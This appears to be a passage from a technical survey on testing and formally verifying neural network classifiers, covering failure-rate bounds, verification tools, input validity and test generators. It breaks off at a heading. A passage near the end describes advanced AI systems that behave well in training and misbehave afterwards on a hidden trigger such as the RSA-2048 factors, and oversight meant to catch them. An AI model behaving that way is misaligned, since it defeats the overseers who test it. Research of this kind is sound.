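If 10,000 tests produce no failures and w is 100, the failure rate is at most 0.03 per cent in testing and at most 3 per cent in use. The worst case occurs when all the errors lie among inputs that are 100 times as common in use as in testing.

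Bishop and Povyakalo derived the corresponding result for a system that faces several classes of demand, such as different reactor emergencies. In their example, the system has passed 3,000 tests, only 6 of them on the rarest class. If that class makes up 0.2 per cent of real demands, as it did of the tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If it makes up 10.2 per cent, w is 51 (10.2 divided by 0.2) and the limit rises to 5.1 per cent. An exact calculation gives 4.0 per cent, because six tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent on that class, which makes up 10.2 per cent of demands.

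In this example, lowering the limit for the same shift to about 0.22 per cent takes only 300 more clean tests of the rare class. A developer of a driving system could similarly collect extra night photos in case customers drive at night more than expected.

This works because the engineers can name the classes and the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. For single images, a change that nobody would notice can make w huge. Suppose the test camera adds Gaussian noise to each of the 3,072 values, and the camera in use adds noise with a standard deviation 10 per cent larger. For a given scene, a typical picture from the new camera is about 10¹³ times as likely under the new noise as under the old. The bound becomes worthless, although the network may work just as well. In practice, anyone who quotes a modest w is describing broad conditions such as darkness or rain, and assuming that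 the remaining differences don't matter to the network.

If testing could never have produced some of the inputs in use, no finite w exists for them. One can still set those inputs aside. If they make up a share s of the inputs in use, and w holds for the rest, the failure rate is at most

3w/n + s

With the earlier figures and an s of 20 per cent, the limit is 23 per cent. More tests from the old source cannot bring it below 20 per cent, because the network might fail on every new input.

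An attacker who can find an input in the error set and is free to use it can raise the failure rate to 100 per cent, even if random testing would practically never find an error.

### Lower and upper bounds on failure

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, argued that security needs verification, meaning a compelling argument that a system will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A tester who finds n inputs that cause failures knows that at least n such inputs exist, but an engineer needs to know the maximum number that could exist to guarantee security.

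The rule of three gives an upper bound on the probability of failure under one distribution. It does not limit how many inputs fail or how easily someone could find them. Goodfellow and Papernot accept that testing on natural inputs is enough for traditional applications, where nobody is trying to cause errors.

Testing with attacks is one-sided in the same way. A network's accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, while a proof gives a lower limit. If an attack fails to fool a network on 60 of 100 photos, and a proof shows that for 45 of them no permitted change can fool it, its true robust accuracy on those 100 photos is between 45% and 60%.

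### Proving that a neighbourhood is free of errors

A typical proof covers one photo and all permitted changes to it, such as every change of up to 8 levels per pixel value. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, limits on what each unit in the network can output for any image in that set. If these limits guarantee that the correct class outscores every other class, the network classifies every image in the set correctly.

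A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show how this works. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let two ReLU units compute

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The network outputs a + b, and the task is to prove that this never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the claim, which is true because only one of the two units can be positive at a time. The method misses this because it bounds each unit separately.

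A better method keeps a linear formula for each limit. Let z = x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so a ≤ (1 + z)/2 and b ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels z and gives a + b ≤ 1, which proves the claim.

In deep networks, even linear limits often become too loose. Many tools then use branch and bound, which picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. The unit passes its input on unchanged in one case and outputs zero in the other, so it is exactly linear in both and the limits tighten. However, k such units can require up to 2ᵏ cases.

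Other tools use a general-purpose solver. They write the network as equations, with a yes-or-no variable for each undecided ReLU, and have the solver search for an image in the neighbourhood that gets a wrong label. Any solution it finds is an adversarial example, and a proof that the equations have no solution is a proof that the neighbourhood contains no error. For ReLU networks, both approaches can settle every case given unlimited time and exact arithmetic.

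### What the tools can handle

According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first system of this kind worked on networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. Since 2020, developers have compared their tools in an annual competition. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs must have and a time limit. The latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

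The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, settled 1,551. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of α,β-CROWN won the previous year, settling 2,575 tasks from a smaller set of benchmarks.

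The winner's success rate of 94 per cent depends on which tasks the organisers of each benchmark chose, so it doesn't measure the share of photos on which networks are safe. The CIFAR-100 organisers, for example, removed images that simple bound propagation could already verify and kept some with known errors. The benchmarks also tend to use small networks or allow only limited changes. Two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and each input value can change by only 1 level. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has 18 tasks, and the easiest allow a change to just one pixel.

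One set of experiments reported by Ladner and colleagues better shows how much a proof can cover. The experiments used networks trained specifically to be both robust and easy to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and largest change per value | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved correct for every permitted change | Undecided |
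|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the true robust accuracy is between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent. For the wide network at 2/255, it is between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent, so the tool's time limit matters as much as the network. Provable robustness also comes with lower accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is far more accurate on unaltered photos, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is more than twice the proved figure here, although it has not been proved.

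A proof can cover much more when a network has few inputs. The competition includes 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers describing the situation. The properties to be proved for these networks apply to whole ranges of situations instead of the surroundings of one example. Another benchmark has controllers with two to six inputs, and the tools must prove a safety property for every state within the stated limits. Part of this property is that a system starting in a state marked as safe stays within the safe states. This condition is a formula that a computer can check everywhere. No such formula exists for "this is a photo of a truck", so a proof about photos has to rely on examples that people have labelled.

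Some benchmarks use a generative model to describe more natural changes. In one, a network turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image of a car ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the intended distance for every combination of the five numbers in a small range. The proof covers a continuous family of realistic scenes, but only those the generator can produce. A benchmark for indoor robots instead encloses the images that result from real camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

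The main competition benchmark for language uses small classifiers that take a sentence as 30 numbers. The tools prove that every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label. The proof does not cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers, so an unforeseen rewording could land outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and checks the next token (a word or piece of a word) predicted by GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The method's calculated limits are approximate, so it widens them by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it approved 54 per cent of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002, but that factor allowed some false approvals in the experiments. With a factor of 2, the approval rate fell to 40 per cent, and random sampling and attacks found no false approvals in 450 cases across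 GPT-2 and a smaller model. Choosing a factor because tests have found no false approvals so far gives weaker evidence than a proof.

Verification tools have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 955 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Another gave 94, and the winner gave one. Rounding is also a problem, because most proofs treat numbers as exact while computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

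### Proofs from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for bound propagation. It replaces the network's answer with a vote. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p, which is above one half, the vote stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

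r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Moving the image by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. No region that contains a fraction p of the original cloud loses more of it than a half-space facing directly away from the movement. That half-space's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half exactly when r equals σΦ⁻¹(p). This worst-case bound holds for every network.

Nobody knows p exactly, but the system can estimate a lower limit from the noisy copies. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the rule of three puts p at 0.9997 or more with 95 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius is 0.86. If a million copies all got the same label, the radius would rise only to about 1.13, because Φ⁻¹ grows very slowly as p approaches 1.

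A Euclidean radius of 0.86 is larger than the usual attack limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but it does not cover a change of only 4 levels in each of the 3,072 values, which is a distance of about 0.87. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original network may still make errors right next to the photo. The noise of about 64 levels per value can also hide details the network needs to classify the photo correctly. Each answer takes thousands of runs of the network, and there is a small chance that the estimate of p was too high.

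### Bounding the volume of errors

A few methods estimate how much of the input space has some property. Random sampling is enough for a rough estimate. If a network labels none of 10,000 uniformly random images "truck", then its truck region fills at most 0.03 per cent of the space, with 95 per cent confidence, again by the rule of three. A region of that size could still contain more than 10⁷³⁹⁴ images, including every truck photo ever taken.

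One way to get a proof is to cut the input space into small boxes and use bound propagation on each. The property holds throughout some boxes, fails throughout others, and remains undecided in the rest. For a controller with two inputs, cutting each range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes. If the property holds in 7,000 and fails in 2,800, it holds in between 70 and 72 per cent of the space. Splitting the 200 undecided boxes narrows this interval. But with 3,072 inputs, cutting each range into only two parts gives about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

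Some tools narrow down where the inputs that break a property can lie. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly shrinks a shape that is certain to contain all of them, as Ladner and colleagues describe. The volume of that shape is an upper limit on the volume of the errors. If the distribution of the inputs is also known, as it may be for a few sensor readings, the probability that an input falls inside the shape is an upper limit on the failure rate in use. For photos, the volume of the errors is a poor guide to the failure rate, because photos fill so little of the input space.

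### From known photos to new ones

Neighbourhood proofs for a test set start from inputs already collected. Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limits in this. Nobody can list every point around which a classifier should give a constant answer, because nobody can foresee every natural input. The neighbourhoods are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep them small so that people agree everything inside has the same label, but the true region with that label is probably larger and far less regular. A photo of a truck shifted one pixel to the left still shows a truck, but it normally falls outside the original photo's neighbourhood.

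The 10,000 test photos behind the 35.49 per cent figure are a sample, so about 35 per cent of new photos from the same source, give or take a percentage point, should also have a neighbourhood that a tool could prove free of errors. The estimate does not identify which new photos these are.

A system could also run the proof on each new image. The right label is unknown, but the proof can still show that the network gives the same answer for every image within a distance r of it. Suppose an attacker has altered a photo by no more than r. If the proof succeeds on the altered image, the network gives the original photo the same label, so a wrong answer on the altered image means the network was also wrong on the original. If the system gives no answer whenever the proof fails, attacks of that size cannot raise its rate of wrong answers above the network's error rate on unaltered photos, which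 an ordinary test can estimate.

A system that answers only when it can prove that its classification stays the same within radius r of the input photo could refuse very often. An attacker may move a photo to the edge of its proved neighbourhood, where a new proof of radius r fails. Only photos with a proved neighbourhood of radius 2r are certain to get an answer after every permitted change. Proofs that take minutes are also too slow for a moving car.

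A proof about the whole input space does not have to start from a particular photo. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is about one property that such a proof could establish, global robustness. Roughly, a network is globally robust if no small change to any input turns one confident answer into a different one. The definition is limited to confident answers because any classifier that uses two labels must switch between them somewhere. A network that confidently called every image a frog would meet this definition, so global robustness does not guarantee correct answers.

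Proving correctness requires first stating which inputs the system should get right and what the right answers are. Goodfellow and Papernot call these inputs the legal inputs, and note that they often far outnumber the examples in a benchmark's test set.

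## Which unseen inputs a system should handle

Suppose a classifier trained only on animal photos receives a photo of a dog with faint adversarial noise added. No camera would produce that exact image, so it is off-distribution, but anyone can see the dog, and "dog" is the right label. An ordinary photo of a parked car is also off-distribution, but none of the classifier's labels fits it. Images common in the training data can also lack a clear right label, such as blurred animals at dusk whose species nobody can name.

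A developer therefore can't decide what a system should handle just by asking how unusual an input is. Goodfellow and Papernot gave no rule for identifying the legal inputs, the ones a model should get right. Others have decided which inputs are legal according to what people recognise, where the system will operate, or what an attacker would send.

### New appearances and new classes

Machine learning researchers distinguish two ways that inputs in use can differ from the training data. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a network trained on daytime photos must recognise dogs at night. Formally, the probability of each input, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y | x), does not. Under semantic shift, inputs from new classes appear, as when an animal classifier is given photos of cars.

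A system should usually keep answering correctly under covariate shift, but under semantic shift it has no correct label to give. The distinction depends on the list of labels. A dog breed missing from the training data is a covariate shift for a classifier that only has to output the label "dog", but a semantic shift for one that labels breeds. If the developer adds the label "no animal", photos of cars have a correct label too. Neither term covers how far an input can shift before classifying it stops making sense, as when fog is too thick for anyone to see the dog.

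### What people can recognise

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". Conventional software often checks its inputs. For example, a function that computes square roots of positive numbers should report an error when it receives a negative one. An animal classifier has no such check, so it assigns an animal label even to an image of a car.

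Validity is different from realism. A heavily edited photo of a dog may look absurd and still be valid, because people can tell that it shows a dog. Validity also differs from resemblance to the training data, as Riccio and Tonella's experiments show. They asked 220 crowd workers to label images from five programs that generate test inputs, or to say that an image belonged to no class. Two workers saw each image. Riccio and Tonella also ran two automated checks that reject images unlike the training data.

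The checks and the workers disagreed in both directions, though the samples were small. One generator produced 100 black-and-white pictures of digits for a network trained on colour photos of house numbers. One check rejected all of them and the other rejected 99, but the workers agreed with each other about 76 and judged 46 of those to be valid house numbers. Another generator made 20 pictures for an ImageNet classifier. Both checks accepted all 20, but the workers agreed about only ten and rejected four of those as meaningless. The fine details of these pictures resembled those of real photos, but the whole did not form an object.

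The definition relies on experts in the domain, and crowd workers are expert enough for house numbers but not for X-rays. It also doesn't cover inputs that people disagree about. The two workers disagreed on 24 to 32 per cent of the house-number images from each of the five generators. Riccio and Tonella left those images out of their validity figures, but a system in use has to handle them. Validity also doesn't depend on whether the system will ever receive the input. A child's drawing of a dog is valid for an animal classifier, but a camera in a forest will hardly ever photograph one, while it may photograph invalid inputs such as cars every day.

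### Undefined behaviour

Goodfellow and Papernot asked whether developers should guarantee a model's behaviour only for natural inputs or for arbitrary ones too. They noted that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have undefined behaviour for some inputs. For example, the C standard doesn't define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array, so a compiler can translate such a program into any instructions and still be correct.

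A developer could take the same attitude to static: the classifier may return any label, and none of them counts as an error.

But the comparison is limited, because C programmers can look up what the language forbids and control what they write, whereas nobody has a list of legal images and the owner of a camera doesn't control what passes in front of it. Undefined behaviour is also a notorious source of security holes. Attackers can take over a computer by sending data that makes a faulty program write past the end of an array. Leaving behaviour undefined is reasonable only if the input cannot arrive or every possible response is tolerable.

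### Where the system will work

Engineers in transport usually start from an operational domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. Some domains are simple. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, engineers can give a range for each of the five inputs, and a program can check whether a situation falls within those ranges.

For a camera, the operational domain has to describe the world rather than pixel values. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), for example, limits its framework to limited-access highways. That description rules out children playing in a residential street but includes a sofa in the fast lane, even if no sofa appears in the training data. An input can therefore be off-distribution and well inside the operational domain. The car may also leave its domain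 without warning, for example if fog comes down when it is supposed to drive only in clear weather. It then needs a safe way to stop or return control to the driver.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken. A camera and its computer may work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. ISO notes that such hazards are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

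| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clear road in daylight | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | An oddly painted car that the system handles well | An overturned lorry that the system takes for sky |

Engineers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the system, restricting when it operates, or handing control to someone else. They cannot list the unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO's 2021 draft calls Area 3, so they have to estimate the remaining risk. If they do that by driving and counting failures, the rule of three applies, but only to the conditions in which they drove.

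Unlike the other criteria, this division is based on harm rather than correctness. For example, if a car misclassifies a lamp post as a tree, the error is usually not hazardous.

The ISO standard covers misuse that engineers could reasonably foresee, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. For example, it covers a stop sign blown over by the wind, but not a hacker altering the camera's pictures. In July 2026, ISO began studying a working draft of a second edition, whose scope has the same exclusions. Anyone who relies on the standard alone will therefore not cover inputs from attackers.

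### What an attacker would send

Most research on attacks has assumed that the attacker starts from a given image and can change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real systems in which attackers face that restriction, and sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to send.

| What the attacker can send | Example |
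|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to escape a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguised face, shown to cameras while guards watch |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that still delivers its advert |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

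An attacker may prefer a change that is hard to notice, but will use a larger change or start from a different input if they can't find one. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with an odd border or a cropped picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

Researchers often illustrate the danger of small changes with a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it always works. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody tampers with them.

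Researchers kept studying small changes partly because a small enough change leaves the right label the same, so they can test millions of new images without anyone looking at them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy treated small changes as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. So far, solutions mostly haven't carried over. Gilmer's team took the digit network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and altered only the background, leaving each digit and the pixels around it untouched. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy under this attack was zero. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also fooled the network, typically after about six tries.

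An attacker may be able to cause an error without altering any input, by submitting ordinary inputs until the system misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Users fooled an app that detects hot dogs in roughly this way, with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. Defences can make this attack easier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench misclassify 12.5 per cent of unaltered photos on average, compared with about 4.9 per cent for comparable ordinary networks. An attacker submitting random photos would therefore need about 8 tries to get an error from the defended network and about 20 from the ordinary one.

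Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Robust training lowers these networks' accuracy on ordinary photos by 7.6 points and gives them 53.4 per cent accuracy under attack. If an ordinary network gets every attacked photo wrong, and all errors are equally serious, the defended network makes fewer errors overall only when more than 7.6 / (7.6 + 53.4), or about 12 per cent, of the inputs are attacks of that kind. Gilmer and colleagues report a threshold of 7.1 per cent for one earlier defence.

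The paper also records a disagreement about the size of the error set. Its main text argues that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the inputs that the attacker can send. Goodfellow, one of its authors, dissented in a separate passage, arguing that volume is irrelevant in most cases. In Goodfellow's view, ordinary use depends on how often errors occur, while security depends on whether they are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by different networks. For example, the fast gradient sign method picks a single point near each image, and these points reliably fool undefended networks even though together they have no volume. Goodfellow was also an author of the 2014 claim, and this view helps in interpreting it. Even if networks are wrong on most of the input space, we can infer little from that alone about how dangerous they are.

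### Correct on average, acceptable everywhere

A system that faces unexpected inputs can't be right about all of them, but it may be able to avoid doing serious harm. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a system should perform well on average and behave acceptably on every input, a standard that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes and develops. Acceptable behaviour includes honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting. Christiano also wanted the acceptability requirement to be modest enough that adding it would not make a hard task much harder.

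For some systems, a simple rule outside the network can guarantee acceptable behaviour. A few lines of conventional code between the network and the engine can stop a delivery robot from going faster than walking pace, whatever the network outputs. This rule is easy to check and covers every possible image, but no comparable rule guarantees that the robot will recognise a dog.

The same method fails when acceptable behaviour depends on the situation. Stopping is safe for a robot on a pavement but may be deadly for a car on a motorway, and the car depends on its network to work out where it is. The requirement must also be one that some system could meet. If an attacker replaces a car's camera picture with a recording of an empty road, no system can detect the pedestrian ahead from that picture. Testers should therefore consider whether the action was reasonable given the input, not only whether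 the result was good.

Testing for behaviour that is always acceptable is much harder than testing for a low failure rate. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works through a simple case, in which every failure rate is equally likely before testing and the inputs in use come from the same source as the tests. After n tests without an unacceptable response, the chance of at least one in the next m uses is

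m / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over the next 100 uses but 50 per cent over the next 10,000. Tests alone therefore give reasonable assurance only if they greatly outnumber the system's future uses.

The post is mainly about advanced AI systems that might behave well during training and badly afterwards. In its starkest example, a system misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factorised when the post appeared. Testers could not construct such an input, but one might turn up later if someone published the factors. Christiano suggested letting testers describe a type of input, such as "contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one, and then having a strong overseer judge how the system would behave. The overseer would need to look inside the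 system, because there would be no concrete input to run it on.

### Three questions for each kind of input

The criteria above fit together if a developer asks three questions about each kind of input:

1. Can it reach the system, either naturally or because an attacker sends it?
2. Would competent people agree on the right answer?
3. If they would not, which response is safe?

The developer doesn't need to set requirements for inputs that can't reach the system. If an input can reach it and people agree on the answer, the system should give that answer. If people disagree or no answer exists, the system should abstain whenever a wrong label would mislead someone. Otherwise, any label is acceptable as long as it causes no harm.

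The same image can lead to different requirements in different systems. One system might be a wildlife camera, sealed in a box in a forest, that identifies passing animals so biologists can count them. Another might be a website for pet adverts that lets anyone upload a photo and uses a classifier to block the sale of protected species.

| Input | Wildlife camera | Advert website |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in fog | Answer correctly | Answer correctly |
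| Dog with adversarial noise | No requirement | Answer correctly |
| Car | Abstain | Abstain |
| Static | Abstain | Stay harmless |
| Ambiguous animal | Stay harmless | Abstain |

Both systems may receive foggy photos, since fog is common in forests and sellers also take photos outdoors. They should recognise a dog in fog as long as people can make it out, even if all their training photos were taken in sunshine. If the fog is too thick for people to tell what it is, the dog counts as an ambiguous animal.

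Someone could add adversarial noise to the wildlife camera's pictures only by intercepting them between the lens and the network. Anyone with that much access could change the counts directly, so the developer can reasonably ignore such noise. On the website, users control every pixel of their photos. Someone selling a protected parrot has a good reason to alter its photo until the classifier names a common species. The changes can be large as long as buyers can still see what is for sale. The website's classifier should therefore withstand borders, filters and drawn lines as well as faint noise, and should identify dogs correctly under the same changes.

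The camera system should not count a car on a forest track as an animal, and the website should send a picture of a car in the pet adverts to a member of staff. Static matters for the camera because a failing sensor could produce thousands of noisy frames. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave noise to a CIFAR-10 network, about half of its errors were labelling the noise as a frog, so a broken camera could add many false frogs to the count. On the website, a picture of static doesn't offer a protected animal for sale, so its label doesn't matter unless the site automatically reports the seller to the police.

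An animal that could be a dog or a wolf hardly affects a season's count, so either label is acceptable from the camera. The camera should not label it a bear if that would close the forest to visitors. On the website, whether the animal is a dog or a wolf may determine whether the sale is legal, so the classifier should refer the case to a person who can ask for documents.

The evidence needed to show that a system answers correctly also depends on where the input comes from. A developer can collect foggy photos and measure the error rate on them, but needs attacks or proofs for deliberate changes.

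"No requirement" is the most likely of the four outcomes to change. If the biologists later let the public upload photos to the same classifier, some photos may contain adversarial noise, which nobody will have tested for. The developer of a chatbot that accepts any text from anyone can rule out few inputs in this way.

### When people cannot settle the answer

Some questions have a right answer that people can't see in the input. A doctor may be unable to tell from a photo whether a mole is cancerous, but a laboratory can tell by examining the tissue. If a network learns to predict the laboratory's result better than doctors can, a rule that counts only inputs people label confidently would exclude the cases where the network is most useful.

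The remedy is to ask whether some agreed procedure would determine the right answer. The most common procedure is human recognition. This also helps with altered images. Adversarial noise in a photo doesn't change the mole, so the laboratory's result is still the right answer. A computer-generated picture of a mole has no right answer, however realistic it looks, because there is no tissue to examine. The drawback is cost, since a developer who wants to test the network with a new type of camera needs new photos of moles that a laboratory has examined.

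Other questions have no procedure for determining the correct answer. For example, people disagree about whether a remark is insulting, and they may still disagree after considering it for longer. The developer then has to choose whose judgement to use, or let the system report how opinions differ.

Small panels also hide disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of people would accept a blurred picture as a house number. Two randomly chosen people will both accept it 36 per cent of the time, both reject it 16 per cent, and disagree 48 per cent. If researchers discard the disagreements, as Riccio and Tonella did, the picture is labelled "valid" in about 69 per cent of the remaining cases and "invalid" in the rest, depending only on who was asked. More assessors would show that the picture is ambiguous.

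### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the right answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define this failure with the help of an oracle o, which gives the right label and may be either a person or the true rule. A change to an input is a nuisance change if the oracle's label stays the same, and a semantic change if it does not. For a classifier D, an original input x and a changed input x*, the two failures are:

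- too much sensitivity: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x)
- too much invariance: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x)

The same error can show that a network is too sensitive or too invariant, depending on which image the search started from. If a network gives the label "ostrich" to a picture that clearly shows a dog, it was too sensitive if the picture began as a photo of a dog, and too invariant if it began as a photo of an ostrich. A search that starts only from dogs and makes only small changes will miss many of the errors that a search from ostriches would find.

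To find such images directly, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image's values into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The list starts with one score for each class, and the remaining numbers don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photo with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse to obtain a new image.

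The new images looked like the photo that had supplied the ignored numbers, but they had exactly the same class scores as the other photo, including all 1,000 scores for ImageNet. So a picture could show almost anything and still receive any given set of scores. The network was a reasonably good classifier, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG19 and 24.7 per cent for ResNet-50, two standard designs. Jacobsen and colleagues also used a gradient search to produce similar images, with approximately matching scores, for an ordinary ResNet-152, which isn't reversible.

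Some invariance is necessary. An ImageNet photo has far more pixel values than a classifier has output scores, so enormous numbers of images must share the same scores, and a good classifier should give the same answer for a dog seen from the left and from the right. The fault is that images of different things also get the same scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Once a network predicts the label well from a few features, using the others reduces this loss only a little. In Haldar and colleagues' example of birds and insects, a classifier that relies on wing length may ignore the beak. It would then still classify a picture with a bird's wings and an insect's head as a bird.

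Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while the main network is trained to prevent this. If the main network succeeds completely, the scores must contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label. They proved that the scores keep this information when the distribution of inputs changes, provided that the ignored numbers do not become more informative about the label and that combining them with the scores gives no more information about the label than the scores alone.

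Training against small changes can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to resist changes up to a fixed size were more vulnerable to invariance errors than undefended networks, even when the attack stayed within that size. A fixed limit is a crude way to decide which changes a network should ignore, because changes of the same size may leave a digit readable or turn it into a different digit. A network that has learned to ignore every change within the limit misclassifies the digit in the second case.

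The same problem affects proofs. A verification tool may prove that a network labels every image in a neighbourhood "3", but if the neighbourhood contains a clear 8, the tool has proved that the network makes an error. Small limits on how much an image can change, such as the usual one for CIFAR-10, avoid this. With larger changes, the original label may no longer be correct, so someone has to look at the new image and label it.

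## Generating test inputs that belong to the task

A test set contains only the situations that someone has collected and labelled. To test a classifier on other situations, engineers use test input generators, programs that make new images and search for ones the classifier gets wrong. Most start from a seed, an image with a known label that the classifier gets right, and alter it until the classifier's answer changes. They keep the seed's label for the new image, so nobody has to label it. If the new image no longer shows anything the task covers, or has become a good example of another class, that label is wrong and the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.

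### Ways to make a new image

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the seed's pixels directly. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole image, covers part of it with a small patch of random pixels, or changes the values in scattered squares. DLFuzz adds noise chosen to make a mistake more likely. Both programs can only alter a collected photo, so if the collection has no dog seen from behind, neither can make one. They mainly find errors off the data manifold. Riccio and Tonella point out that most of the pixel changes would rarely occur in real use unless the camera malfunctioned, which makes the programs better suited to security testing.

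Pixel changes can be more realistic than this. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) altered images with artificial fog, rain, blur and brightness changes, without the strict size limits that researchers use for attacks. They also counted how many seed images ever led to an error. With the seed-picking rule of an earlier tool, TensorFuzz, only 7 per cent did, because the rule kept picking the same few images. With a rule that spread the attempts more evenly, 78 per cent did.

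Sinvad creates test images with a generative model instead of changing pixels directly. One such model, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code, a short list of numbers, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Training makes the rebuilt images resemble the originals and pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, so a small change to a code usually produces another plausible image. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the code, decodes the result, and keeps changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake.

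The output can be a digit in handwriting that isn't in the dataset, so Sinvad can move much further from the seed than DLFuzz and find errors on the manifold. Sinvad can't produce anything the generative model has not learned. A related tool, Feature Perturbations, changes values in the generative model's early layers but keeps them within the range that occurred in training.

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella developed, generates inputs by editing a description of the object. For a handwritten digit, it traces the strokes as curves, moves the points that control the curves, and redraws the digit. The description clearly defines what may vary, but a person has to find a good one for each task. Riccio and Tonella found none for the varied photos in ImageNet.

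### Automatic checks for meaningless images

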